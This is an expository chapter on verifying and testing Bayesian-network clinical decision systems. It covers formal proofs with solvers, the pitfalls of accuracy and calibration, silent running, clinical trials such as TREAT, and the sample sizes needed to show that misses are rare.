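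Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities in medical networks for liver and bile diseases, then measured the average probability the networks gave to the diseases patients actually had. Even large errors lowered this average only slightly. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (2013) offers two main explanations. Random errors raise some posteriors and lower others, so their effects partly cancel out in the average. Many posteriors were also close to 0% or 100%, where errors change them little. For example, halving the odds of a diagnosis with a probability of 99.9% lowers that probability only to 99.8%.

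Agnieszka Oniśko and Marek Druzdzel instead rounded the probabilities in HEPAR II, a large network for liver disorders, and in six smaller medical networks, using coarser and coarser scales. Diagnostic accuracy barely changed as long as no probability became zero. A zero makes a combination of values impossible, and no later evidence can change that. Douthwaite's copy of ALARM contains five zeros, all in the table for the oxygen level of blood leaving the lungs. Someone should check whether those combinations are impossible or just rare.

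An experiment on Pathfinder, a network for diagnosing lymph node diseases, led to a different conclusion. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013), researchers ran 60 cases on each altered network and counted how often the known diagnosis came out as the most probable. Larger random errors gave worse results. The researchers concluded that the probabilities were crucial, at least in Pathfinder, and that experts were needed to supply them. Pradhan and colleagues had measured success with an average, which can hardly change even when a small shift in probability moves the correct diagnosis from first place to second.

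None of these experiments tests whether the network's structure is right. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman, 2013) compared three models that made different assumptions about how diseases combine to produce findings. It used 20 difficult published cases, often of patients with several diseases. One model tended to give probabilities that were much too high, and another gave probabilities that were much too low. The third, a "noisy OR" model, in which each disease can cause a finding independently of the others, came closest to the reference diagnoses but still differed from them substantially. More precise numbers might not correct such differences.

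### How a good average can hide a dangerous number

Average accuracy is a poor measure of safety for a system that treats rare emergencies. Suppose a developer editing ALARM's vascular resistance table accidentally copies the row for patients without anaphylaxis over the row for patients with it. Vascular resistance then no longer affects the probability of anaphylaxis, which stays at 1% for everyone. With a treatment threshold of 2%, the system will never give adrenaline.

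A standard accuracy test would not detect this mistake. Before it was made, the probability of anaphylaxis never rose above 3.2%, so the most probable answer was always "no anaphylaxis", which was correct for 99% of patients and still is. The average probability the network gives to the true state falls only from 98.06% to 98.02%, assuming the original tables were right.

Unnecessary adrenaline doses also drop, from 2,970 per 10,000 patients to zero, which could look like an improvement. A tester can detect the problem only by looking separately at the 100 patients who have anaphylaxis. Before the mistake, 98 of them would have received adrenaline, and now none would.

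## What can be proved about a network before it is used?

A developer could find that copied row without any patient data. A program that checks every combination of readings in the damaged network will find none that leads to adrenaline. Because the program checks them all, this result is a proof. Computer scientists have found ways to prove such properties even for networks with too many combinations to check one by one.

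### From a probability to a yes or no

A network with a treatment threshold is a function that takes a patient's findings and returns yes or no. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) call this the decision function in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*.

Take an invented network in which anaphylaxis has a prior probability of 1% and three possible findings, with no arrows between them:

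| Finding | With anaphylaxis | Without anaphylaxis | Factor if present | Factor if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 80% | 4% | 20 | 0.21 |
| Low blood pressure | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.14 |
| High airway pressure | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |

Each finding multiplies the odds of anaphylaxis by its factor. For a rash the factor is 80/4 = 20, and for no rash it is 20/96, or about 0.21. The prior odds are 1 to 99. If the benefit of adrenaline is 10 times its harm, the threshold is a probability of 1/11, or odds of 1 to 10. The system therefore recommends adrenaline when the product of the three factors is at least 99/10 = 9.9.

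| Rash | Low blood pressure | High airway pressure | Product | Posterior | Adrenaline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 360 | 78% | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 27 | 21% | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 17 | 15% | yes |
| yes | no | no | 1.3 | 1.3% | no |
| no | yes | yes | 3.8 | 3.6% | no |
| no | yes | no | 0.28 | 0.3% | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.18 | 0.2% | no |
| no | no | no | 0.01 | 0.01% | no |

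Writing R, B and A for the three findings, the last column is the logical formula

R and (B or A)

The formula contains no probabilities, but it gives the same recommendation as the network for all eight kinds of patient. It can be drawn as a decision diagram, a flowchart that checks one finding at a time. If the patient has no rash, the answer is no. If the patient has a rash, the answer is yes when blood pressure is low and otherwise depends on the airway pressure.

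Changing the threshold changes the function. If the benefit is 50 times the harm, the product only has to reach 1.98, and the system recommends adrenaline for any two of the three findings. A proof for one threshold therefore does not apply to another.

### Clinical requirements in logical form

Write f(x) = 1 if the system recommends the drug for a patient with findings x, and f(x) = 0 if it does not.

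**A worse finding never makes the disease less likely.** If patient y has every abnormal finding that patient x has, and perhaps more, then f(x) ≤ f(y). A function with this property is called monotone. The formula above is monotone because adding an abnormal finding never changes the result from yes to no. The clinical requirement is slightly stronger because it concerns the probability itself, while f shows only whether the probability reaches the threshold.

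**No single finding can trigger the drug.** The table confirms that f = 0 whenever exactly one of R, B and A is true. But if someone enters the rate of rashes among patients without anaphylaxis as 0.4% instead of 4%, the factor for a rash rises to 200. A rash alone then gives a product of 12.7, and the system recommends adrenaline.

A requirement about faulty readings needs careful wording. A developer might want to prove that one faulty reading can never change the recommendation from withholding a drug to giving it, but no useful system can meet that requirement. If we change the findings of a patient who should not get the drug one at a time until they match those of a patient who should, at least one of those changes must flip the recommendation.

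Another problem is that the proof covered only patients with all three values recorded. If a nurse enters the rash and nothing else, the product is 20, and the system recommends adrenaline based on that one finding. To cover patients with missing readings, the developer has to add "not recorded" as a third possible value of each input, which raises the number of combinations from 8 to 27.

**The system never recommends a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy.** Formally, if the allergy is true, then f = 0. An influence diagram can easily break this rule. In the antibiotic example from the second section, the narrow drug scored 84 and no treatment scored 36. If the developer subtracts 30 points for an allergy to the narrow drug, the drug still scores 54 and beats no treatment. With those utilities, the penalty would have to exceed 70 points for no treatment to score higher under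 every possible set of posteriors. A separate rule that blocks the drug regardless of the scores is much easier to prove correct.

### Compiling a network into a diagram

A table for 30 yes-or-no findings would have about a billion rows. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012, first published in 2003), Chan and Darwiche build the diagram without writing out the table. Their method works for networks where the disease is the only parent of every finding, as in the example above. After the program has processed some of the findings, only the product so far matters. If the products on two paths lead to the same answers whatever the remaining findings are, the program merges the paths.

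The diagrams for random networks with 30 findings averaged about 50,000 nodes when the program took the findings in a good order. A network that classified mushrooms from 22 features had about 10¹⁴ possible inputs, but its diagram had only 43,638 nodes.

Once the diagram exists, many checks are quick. A program can count the combinations that lead to treatment, or test whether two networks always give the same answer. Chan and Darwiche suggest using this test to check whether rounding a network's probabilities changes any decision. A hospital could also use it to see whether an updated probability table alters any recommendation, and for which patients.

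Shih and colleagues extended the method to tree-shaped networks. They note that a program can check a diagram for monotonicity in time that grows with the square of the diagram's size. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) applied this approach to examples from medical diagnosis and educational assessment. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) gave an algorithm for Bayesian networks more generally.

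Diagrams can also show how many wrong readings it would take to change a recommendation. Shih (2019) describes this calculation for individual cases in *Explaining Classifiers*. In the adrenaline example, it would take two wrong readings for a patient with no findings to get an unneeded dose, but only one for a patient whose only finding is a rash.

### Searching for a patient who breaks the rule

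Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, turn the compiled diagram into a logical formula. They then run a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a formula true. To prove a rule, the developer adds its opposite to the formula. Any solution describes a patient for whom the rule fails, and if there is no solution, the rule holds for every patient.

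In the adrenaline example, the search for a patient who gets the drug on one finding looks like this:

R and (B or A) and exactly one of R, B, A

There is no solution, because the first part requires at least two findings. With the mistyped rash rate, the first part reduces to R, and the solver returns a patient whose only finding is a rash.

For a larger network, each node, branch and input value in the diagram becomes a true-or-false variable. Further conditions ensure that exactly one path through the diagram is active at a time. Stepka and colleagues measured how long this took on a single processor:

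| Network | Variables | Nodes in diagram | Time to compile | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 2 s | 0.0003 s |
| Child (heart disease in newborns) | 20 | 41 | 4.5 s | 0.018 s |
| ALARM | 37 | 142 | 220 s | 6.6 s |
| Windows 95 printer faults | 76 | 260 | 280 s | 3.4 s |

A developer needs to compile each version of a network only once, so a hundred checks on ALARM would take about 15 minutes. Stepka and colleagues do not say which of ALARM's diagnoses they used. The AMTS would need at least two diagrams, one for each drug.

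In their case study on loans, they trained ten networks on credit records and checked each against 11 rules. Each rule required that an applicant with certain good features be approved. Five networks broke all 11 rules, and the best one met seven. All ten were between 68% and 72% accurate on new records. One that broke every rule was slightly more accurate than the one that met seven, so an accuracy test would not have shown which of the two met more rules.

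Their second type of check tests for monotonicity. The program makes three copies of the network and gives them increasing values of one input. It then looks for an answer that goes from yes to no and back to yes, or the reverse. Three of the ten networks failed, including the one that had met the most rules. For a wealthy applicant without debts, these networks could refuse a loan at an average level of assets but approve it at both a lower and a higher level.

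This check accepts a steady trend in either direction, so it would miss a reversed one. In Douthwaite's copy of ALARM, for example, a high wedge pressure raises the probability of hypovolemia when it should lower it. The check also needs three different values, so an input with only two can never fail. The pneumonia models in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death would therefore pass. The definition that Shih and colleagues use specifies a direction, so a check based on it could catch both mistakes if a clinician states which direction is right.

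### Asking about particular findings

A more recent method skips the compilation. *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) describes a language for stating properties of a network, such as "the probability of anaphylaxis given low vascular resistance is at least 2%". A program checks each statement by ordinary inference. The user can also include a change to a table entry in the statement, to see whether the result would still hold.

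Some of these questions can be answered from the arrows alone. A developer could ask, for example, whether anaphylaxis and airway pressure are independent in ALARM. They are, and a doctor would see at once that an arrow is missing.

Nicoletti and colleagues tested the language on seven networks, the largest of which covers nerve and muscle diseases and has 1,041 variables. Computing simple probabilities took less than a second even on that network, but finding the most probable values of all its variables at once ran out of memory. The method can handle such large networks partly because each question specifies particular findings, so proving that no patient with a recorded allergy gets a drug could take a separate question for every combination of the other findings.

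### Contradictions in clinical rules

Solvers can also check the if-then rules in a treatment system. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008) is an early attempt to use automated proof on medical guidelines.

Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos (2019), in *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT*, tested seven machine-readable examples published by HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data. They used Z3, an SMT solver, which works like a SAT solver but can also handle numbers. One rule applied only to patients who were both 18 or younger and 50 or older, so it could never apply. The writer probably meant ages 18 to 50 and reversed both inequality signs. The other six examples passed, and each check took less than a fifth of a second.

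Passing meant only that some set of values could satisfy the conditions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues did not check whether the resulting actions contradicted one another. They found that the HL7 format had no explicit way to limit a variable's range, so a solver could accept a rule that applies only to patients aged 400.

Conflicts between rules are much more common when patients have several diseases. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, used Z3 to compare the recommendations in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. It found three kinds of conflict:

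| Patients covered by the two rules | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|
| The same patients | 37 |
| One group lies within the other | 115 |
| The groups partly overlap | 2,442 |

In one of the partly overlapping pairs, one rule recommends the drug for patients with chronic kidney disease and the other advises against it for patients with low blood pressure. Each rule is sensible alone, but a patient with both conditions gets contradictory advice. The AMTS could have a similar conflict between adrenaline and morphine. A developer could combine the formulas for the two drugs and use a solver to find any readings that trigger both.

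The weak point is the translation into logic. Xie and Du used a language model for this, and an expert found that it had translated only 80% of 565 rules correctly. The most common error was omitting a condition that appeared only in a heading, such as "treatment for type 2 diabetes", which made the rule apply to people without diabetes. Z3 would have made valid deductions from the wrong rules, so people corrected the translations before the conflict count.

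### Why the cost grows

For a network the size of ALARM, a developer may be able to test every possible input and not need a more sophisticated method. ALARM has 11 variables with no arrow leaving them, including the readings for blood pressure and heart rate, and together they have 279,936 possible combinations of values. If inference takes a millisecond, a program can try them all in less than five minutes, about as long as Stepka and colleagues took to compile the network. If any of these values can also be missing, there are 6.1 million combinations, and trying them all takes 1.7 hours.

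But each additional input with three values triples the work. With 30 such inputs, trying every combination would take more than 6,000 years, so the program has to merge paths.

Arrows between variables make merging harder. In the adrenaline example, one number sums up all the findings so far. ALARM's three heart-rate readings, however, all depend on the true heart rate, which nobody observes directly. After the first reading, the program must track a probability for each possible true rate. If several hidden variables connect the findings, it needs a probability for each combination of their states, and two paths are then less likely to match.

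Shih and colleagues proved in 2018 that compiling is NP-hard even without arrows between the findings, so no known method is fast in every case. The number of variables is a poor guide to how long the checks take. The printer network has twice as many variables as ALARM, but its checks took about half as long.

### Rounding, raw measurements and time

These proofs treat probabilities as exact numbers, but computers round them. Rounding matters only if a posterior is extremely close to the threshold. In the adrenaline example, the products nearest to 9.9 are 17 and 3.8, so rounding errors of about one part in 10¹⁶ cannot change any recommendation. Sampling errors can be large enough to change one, so a system that estimates posteriors by sampling could withhold adrenaline from a patient who always gets it according to the proof.

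The diagrams also need inputs with a limited number of values. The proof begins after the software has turned a blood pressure of 58 into "low", so it does not cover a wrong cutoff or a mix-up of units. An SMT solver can include the conversion, because it can handle conditions such as "pressure below 65". The developer then has to state which pressures are possible.

Time is the hardest to include. If ALARM's 11 readings arrive once a minute, there are about 3 × 10⁵⁴ possible sequences in ten minutes. A closed-loop system is harder still, because each dose changes the later readings. An adrenaline infusion could keep switching on and off, as in the second section, even if each decision satisfied every property described here. To prove that this will not happen, a developer would also need a model of how the patient responds to adrenaline, and the proof would be only as good as that model.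 Nicoletti and colleagues mention research on networks that change over time, but that research concerns which variables are independent, not which treatment the system gives.

### Does the software calculate the network correctly?

A property of the network protects patients only if the software calculates the network's posteriors correctly. Nicoletti and colleagues prove that their checking method is correct, assuming that the inference algorithms it uses are correct. A compiler also relies on probability calculations, so a bug in it could make a false claim appear to be proved.

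In principle, a developer can prove that the code carries out a correct algorithm. A more practical check is to compare the software with a second, reference program that is as simple as possible and shares no code with the first. For a small network, the reference program can add up every case, as in the first section, and a reviewer can confirm its answers by hand. Adding up every case is too slow for ALARM, so the reference program would have to use a faster exact algorithm, still written separately.

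The comparison can cover all 279,936 combinations of ALARM's readings, far more than a test on a few hundred typical patients. It should include the probabilities as well as the recommendations. If the correct posterior is 21% and the software reports 60%, both are above a 9% threshold, so the recommendation would be the same and the error would go unnoticed until the hospital changed the threshold. Finding faults that appear only on some runs, like the one in OpenMarkov, requires repeated tests.

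Tables that contain zeros need an extra test. They can give a combination of readings a probability of zero, and the posterior is then zero divided by zero. A faulty sensor could still produce such a combination, so the specification has to state what the system should do in that case.

### Does the network describe patients correctly?

Neither kind of proof can show that the network is right about patients. The first section's small network has two versions, one for units where 20% of patients have hypovolemia and one for units where 2% do. In both, a low stroke volume raises the probability of hypovolemia, so both satisfy that monotonicity requirement. Software could also calculate both perfectly, yet the two versions rank a different diagnosis first for the same patient.

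The requirements can also be wrong. Sepsis can cause either a high or an abnormally low temperature, so requiring a network to be monotone in temperature would make it worse at describing sepsis. A finding can also correctly lower the probability of a disease, as when a scan that confirms heart failure makes hypovolemia less likely.

A solver can list the patients for whom a network breaks a rule, and clinicians can judge whether the rule or the network is wrong. But finding out whether 20% or 2% of a unit's patients have hypovolemia requires data from that unit.

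## What have tests on patients shown, and how much testing is enough?

Finding out whether a network's diagnoses are right, and whether patients do better when someone acts on them, is much harder than counting how many patients in a unit have hypovolemia. Most researchers have tested their networks only on stored records. The pneumonia network from Utrecht was used at the bedside, and an antibiotic adviser called TREAT went through a randomised trial, but both systems only gave advice.

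### Accuracy on stored records

In the simplest test, researchers build a network from some patients' records and see how well it predicts the rest. The test cannot hurt anyone, but its accuracy figure can mean much less than it seems to.

Abu-Samah, Abdul Razak and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Glycemic Control Decision Support in ICU*, used the records of 210 intensive-care patients in Malaysia to build a network that supports blood glucose control. They report a precision of 71.43%, as the network classified 30 of 42 test patients correctly. The 95% Wilson interval for this figure is 56% to 83%.

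The network predicted how many times nurses would have to measure a patient's glucose (under 69, 69 to 100, or more than 100), not a diagnosis or an insulin dose. The researchers compared its predictions with simulated counts. The patients had received insulin under an older scheme, and a mathematical model of the body was used to estimate how many measurements they would have needed under a newer one called STAR. The network correctly identified 9 of the 12 patients who needed the fewest measurements, but only 5 of the 11 who needed the most.

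A larger study, *Towards Personalized Intensive Care Decision Support Using a Bayesian Network* (Abu-Samah, Abdul Razak and colleagues, 2019), followed with 482 patients from four Malaysian intensive care units. It predicted the average number of measurements per day, divided into three categories. Precision was 90.39% when the categories had equal width, but 67.01% when each held about the same number of patients. Much of the improvement over the earlier study may come from using equal-width categories, which can put nearly everyone into one category and let a program score well by always choosing it.

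The same problem affects predictions of uncommon events. In *Dynamic Decision Support System Based on Bayesian Networks*, Ltifi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2012) estimated each day whether patients in a Tunisian intensive care unit would catch an infection there. Their network was right for 43 of 58 test patients (74%), which they call very encouraging, but it missed 8 of the 17 infections. A program that always answered "no infection" would have been right for 41 patients (71%).

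The list of variables also includes the time between admission and discharge, which nobody knows while the patient is still in the unit. This mistake is easy to make with stored records, because they cover the whole stay. A network that relies on such a variable will do worse at the bedside than in the test.

A network can score perfectly on a test of the wrong task. *An artificial intelligence tool to predict fluid requirement* describes a network that uses a patient's first day in intensive care to predict how much fluid they will receive on the second. The records show how much doctors gave, which may differ from what the patient needed. According to the same paper, clinicians fear overestimating the requirement, and this may contribute to episodes of low blood pressure. Recommendations from a network that predicted their choices perfectly would be just as cautious.

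### The sedation network

Gholami, Bailey and colleagues (2012) explain in *Clinical Decision Support and Closed-Loop Control for Cardiopulmonary Management* that patients on a ventilator often need sedatives, partly because of anxiety. A patient who gets too little sedation may become agitated and pull out a tube. The group built a network that uses six observations, including facial expression, movement and sweating, to estimate whether a patient is agitated. They had about 15,000 measurements from 366 patients at a hospital in Georgia, and used 12,000 to train the network and the remaining 3,052 to test it.

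The published figures for this test seem to contradict one another. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Work Toward Automating Sedation in Intensive Care Units*, a press release from 2011, gives 92% agreement with hospital staff. It also gives false alarms in 18% of test cases and missed agitation in 5%, which would leave only 77% agreement. The counts explain the difference:

| Network's answer | Staff found agitation | Staff found no agitation |
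|---|---|---|
| Agitated | 206 | 48 |
| Not agitated | 125 | 2,628 |

In another 45 cases, the network gave a probability of exactly 50%, so it had no answer. It agreed with staff in 2,834 of 3,052 cases, or just under 93%. The 18% is the share of alarms that were false (48 of 254), and the 5% is the share of "not agitated" answers that were wrong (125 of 2,753). The press release mistakenly presents both as shares of all test cases.

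None of these percentages shows how often the network missed an agitated patient. The network gave an answer in 331 cases where staff found agitation, and it missed the agitation in 125 of them (38%). A program that always answered "not agitated" would have been right in 89% of all the cases where the network gave an answer.

The network missed so many agitated patients partly because it raised an alarm only when it put the probability of agitation above 50%. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, the threshold should be lower. A lower threshold would catch more agitated patients but also cause more false alarms.

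The 45 undecided cases probably reflect gaps in the data. The network's table for agitation has 2,673 rows, one for every combination of the six observations, so the training data supply fewer than five measurements per row on average. A row with no measurements gives a probability of 50%.

The test may also have been too easy. The researchers split the data by measurement rather than by patient, and the average patient contributed 41 measurements, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. The staff who judged a patient's agitation probably also recorded the facial expression and movement. An automatic system would need cameras and sensors to make these observations, and their mistakes could differ from those of the staff.

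James Bailey, one of the researchers, said at the time that the network would in no way replace the nurse as the judge of sedation. A later review, *Research progress in agitation early warning monitoring and new technologies*, still lists closed-loop management of agitation as a direction for future research.

### Calibration near the treatment threshold

A system that gives a drug above a certain probability needs to put each patient on the correct side of that threshold, but the patient's distance from it doesn't affect the decision. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, therefore matters most close to the threshold.

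Suppose the threshold is 10%, as it was for the drug in the second section that halves a 20% risk of death but kills 1% of the people who take it. Two invented networks sort the same 1,000 patients into the same three groups:

| Patients | Share who have the disease | Probability from network A | Probability from network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 85% |

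If we count any probability above 50% as a diagnosis, both networks are right for 929 patients. They also rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same AUC. But network B's probabilities are off by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 for network A.

Yet network B makes the right decision for every group, because 60% and 85% are both well above 10%. Network A leaves the middle group of 100 patients untreated. Treating them would prevent 1.35 deaths among the 15 who have the disease and cause 0.85 among the 85 who do not. Network A's small error therefore causes about one extra death for every 2,000 patients.

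Checking calibration near a threshold takes a lot of data. Suppose a network gives some patients an 8% probability of disease, and 8% of them do have it. The hospital needs about 860 such patients before the 95% interval for the disease rate stays below 10%. If only one patient in ten gets a probability of about 8%, the hospital has to collect about 8,600 records. A test set of 42 or 58 patients gives almost no information about calibration at a threshold.

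### Moving to another hospital

A network trained on one hospital's records can learn patterns specific to that hospital's patients, equipment and practices. It can still do well on records set aside from the same hospital, because they contain the same patterns, so researchers need to test it at another hospital. Kyrimi and colleagues found such a test, or one on later patients, in only 5% of the 123 papers they reviewed.

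A system that works well for patients in one place can do worse when it is used elsewhere. STAR, the insulin scheme in the Malaysian studies, may be an example, though it is not a Bayesian network. Its developers had validated its predictions only on patients from Christchurch, New Zealand, and Abu-Samah and colleagues cite an unpublished study that could not reproduce its performance in Malaysian patients. They suspect that differences between the two populations are the reason, but an unpublished result is weak support for this.

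The larger study by Abu-Samah and colleagues came close to a test in new hospitals. They left out 97 patients with no recorded height when building the network, then used it to make predictions for them. These patients came from two hospitals that had supplied only 17 of the 385 complete records. For the number of daily measurements, precision rose slightly, to 92.05%, but they report that the overall calibration index was lower, at 81.57%. They attribute the lower calibration to the missing heights. A hospital that looked only at precision would have concluded that the network worked better than before.

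Developers can adjust a network for each hospital, as Zalounina, Andreassen and colleagues describe doing when they adapted TREAT, which is based on a Bayesian network, to four hospitals in Europe. A system that recommends antibiotics will always need some adjustment, because the common bacteria and their resistance to drugs vary from place to place. But changing the probability tables creates a new network, and the old test results apply to it only in part.

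### Simulated patients

A simulation can expose a system to situations that no hospital would create on purpose. A tester can disconnect a pressure line during an infusion, load the wrong drug concentration or combine two rare diseases, then repeat the test thousands of times overnight. Simulation is also the safest way to see whether a closed-loop system keeps switching adrenaline on and off.

The result depends on how the simulated patients were created. The Malaysian researchers calculated how sensitive each real patient had been to insulin from hour to hour, then used these values to simulate a different treatment. This assumes that a patient's sensitivity would have been the same under both treatments, so the simulated outcome is wrong if the treatment changes sensitivity.

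A developer could also generate artificial patients from the network's own tables, but the network would then pass any calibration test. Patients generated from Douthwaite's copy of ALARM, for example, would tend to have low wedge pressures in heart failure instead of high ones, and the network would still diagnose them with the correct probabilities. Such a test can find bugs in the inference software but not errors in the tables. To find those, the developer would have to simulate patients with a separate model of the body, ideally one that other people built from other data.

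### Silent running

In silent running, the system receives live data and calculates what it would do, but staff do not see the results and the pump stays disconnected. This tests how the system handles problems that are usually missing from stored records, such as late laboratory results, mixed-up units and monitors that lose their signal.

A trial that recorded the system's decisions without acting on them would quickly expose a badly chosen rule, without giving anyone an unnecessary dose. With ALARM's tables and a 2% threshold, a system that knew each patient's vascular resistance would give adrenaline to 31% of patients. In a 20-bed unit, that is about six patients on the first day, which no doctor would accept.

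Silent running can also test calibration at the threshold. ALARM gives patients with low resistance a 3.2% probability of anaphylaxis. If that is right, about 520 such patients would be enough for the 95% interval to exclude the 2% threshold, and a hospital would see that many among 1,700 patients. But if anaphylaxis affects one patient in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the correct probability after a finding of low resistance is only 0.03%, and the 520 patients will probably include no cases. With no cases, the interval's upper limit would be about 0.7%, well below the threshold, and the hospital would know that the system should not give adrenaline on this finding.

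Here too, the hospital needs an independent check such as the tryptase test. If doctors record only the cases they recognise, they may miss the same patients as the system does, which would make the results look better than they should.

Silent running cannot show what happens after the system gives a drug, because doctors choose the treatment and the next readings reflect their decisions. A fault that appears only when the system reacts to the effects of adrenaline it has given stays hidden until someone connects the pump or simulates both the system and the patient's response.

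### Advice at the bedside in Utrecht

Once staff can see a system's advice, the test also covers how they react to it. The developers of the Utrecht pneumonia network first had to find a reliable way to tell which patients had pneumonia. Its signs also occur in other disorders, and even a pathologist's diagnosis is very unreliable.

Lucas and colleagues asked an infectious-disease expert to assess each patient, then compared the network's diagnoses with the expert's judgements and with those of the intensive-care doctors. The network's diagnoses were clearly closer to the expert's judgements than to the doctors'. This is encouraging if the expert was usually right. But experts had also supplied the network's probabilities, so the network and the expert could have agreed because both made the same mistakes.

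In the clinical trial, doctors recorded a first and a final choice but saw the software's advice in only about half the cases. People often perform differently when they know that someone is measuring them (the Hawthorne effect). The doctors knew they were being measured in every case, so comparing cases with and without advice removes most of this effect. The comparison also accounts for doctors who would have changed their minds without the advice.

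The comparison could still understate the benefit of the advice. A doctor who learns from the advice may also prescribe better in cases where the software shows none, which shrinks the difference between the two groups of cases. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards, but they then need more patients because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

Lucas and colleagues described the trial while it was still under way, so their paper doesn't include its results. The paper shows that a hospital could connect a Bayesian network to its records and offer advice at every bed, but it doesn't show that patients benefited.

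### The TREAT trial

TREAT has stronger support. It advises on empirical antibiotic treatment, which doctors start before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* (Leibovici, Kariv and Paul, 2013) reports that, with TREAT, more patients received appropriate treatment and hospital stays were shorter. The use of broad-spectrum antibiotics also fell.

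The main result is more convincing because the use of broad-spectrum drugs fell. A system can easily raise the share of appropriate treatment by recommending the strongest antibiotics for everyone, much as the first version of the Utrecht system did, but TREAT's advice cannot have worked that way. It seems to have helped doctors match the drug to the patient.

Whether it saved lives is less certain. Leibovici and colleagues point out that the trial was not large enough to show a difference in deaths within one month. Suppose that better treatment reduces such deaths from 12% to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need about

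7.84 × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800 patients

The factor 7.84 comes from requiring 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An improvement in prescribing is easier to detect than an improvement in survival, so researchers often measure prescribing and assume that better prescribing improves survival.

The trial also tested TREAT together with the doctors who used it. They could ignore a bad recommendation, and any dangerous advice they rejected would not have affected the patients' outcomes. A device that acted on every recommendation might do worse with the same network. The trial therefore supports using TREAT as an adviser but provides little evidence about how it would perform if it gave antibiotics by itself.

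### Why so few networks reach patients

TREAT's trial began before the period that Kyrimi and colleagues reviewed. Of the 123 papers in their review, three described small studies of whether a network could influence clinical decisions. None described a trial of a network's effect on care, and nothing in the papers suggested that any of the networks was in clinical use.

Many of the papers did not give other hospitals enough information to try the network. Almost half left out the development and validation steps or only implied them. Only 53% printed the complete graph, and only seven printed all the probability tables. To test any of the other networks, a hospital would have had to ask the developers for the probabilities or estimate them again.

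Few of the papers proposed a user interface for doctors. Kyrimi and colleagues put the share at less than 1%, but they list six examples, which would be about 5%. Only one of those six papers described an evaluation of the interface.

Some researchers may never have intended their network for patients. In *Bayesian Networks in Healthcare*, McLachlan, Dube and colleagues (2020) looked at the same collection and found that papers by computer scientists and mathematicians mainly used a medical problem as a case study for a new method. Papers by clinicians alone explained the disease well but gave much less detail about the network. Papers by mixed teams usually covered both.

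McLachlan and colleagues also suggest that Bayesian networks may be overlooked among competing approaches, since 59% of the papers dealt with heart disease, cancer, mental illness or lung disease, which already attract a lot of research. They did not test this explanation.

Published papers are an imperfect record of what hospitals use. A company may sell a system without describing its network, and a hospital may use a system without writing about it. The reviews still show that most networks in the literature had no safety evidence beyond accuracy on records from the place that developed the network.

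### How many patients would show that misses are rare?

Suppose the developer of a system like the AMTS wants to claim that it misses fewer than 1% of anaphylaxis cases. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases would be 0.99ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The system therefore has to recognise 299 cases in a row. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the miss rate, which gives 300. If the system misses a case, the developer needs more:

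| Misses | Cases needed | Patients if 1 in 100 has anaphylaxis | Patients if 1 in 10,000 has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,900 | 2,990,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 47,300 | 4,730,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 62,800 | 6,280,000 |

ALARM's prior probability of anaphylaxis is 1 in 100. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the developer has to monitor about 3 million patients. At 1,000 patients a year per unit, monitoring them would take 500 units six years.

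A good system could easily fail this test. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss, so the developer should plan for more cases from the start. A system built on ALARM would almost certainly fail, because in ALARM's own tables 2% of patients with anaphylaxis do not have low vascular resistance, and the system would give them no adrenaline.

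The calculation assumes that the system stays the same during testing. If the developer corrects a table after a missed case, the earlier successes belong to a different network, and the count should start again. The count can continue if the developer can prove that the old and new networks give the same recommendation for every earlier patient, for example with the comparison that Chan and Darwiche proposed.

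Unnecessary doses are a separate problem, and a hospital can measure them with fewer patients. If none of about 3,000 patients gets an unnecessary dose, the hospital can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. But if anaphylaxis affects 1 patient in 10,000, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten unnecessary doses for every real case. The developer would probably need a much lower rate and a much larger test.

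A randomised trial would also have too few cases of anaphylaxis to show whether the device recognises it. With an incidence of 1 in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 patients would include about one case. Such a trial could still show whether the device saves nurses time or causes common side effects.

Whether a 1% miss rate is the right target depends on how the system is used. If staff watch the patient as closely as before and the system is only a second chance to notice anaphylaxis, a miss rate of 10% may be acceptable. The developer could show that with 29 cases and no misses. If staff rely on the system and watch less closely, it has to detect anaphylaxis at least as well as they did, so the hospital needs to know how many cases they used to miss.

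### What case collections can replace

Testers could collect the records of 300 confirmed cases from many hospitals and run the system on them, instead of monitoring 3 million patients to find that many cases. This could take months instead of years, and it measures the miss rate directly.

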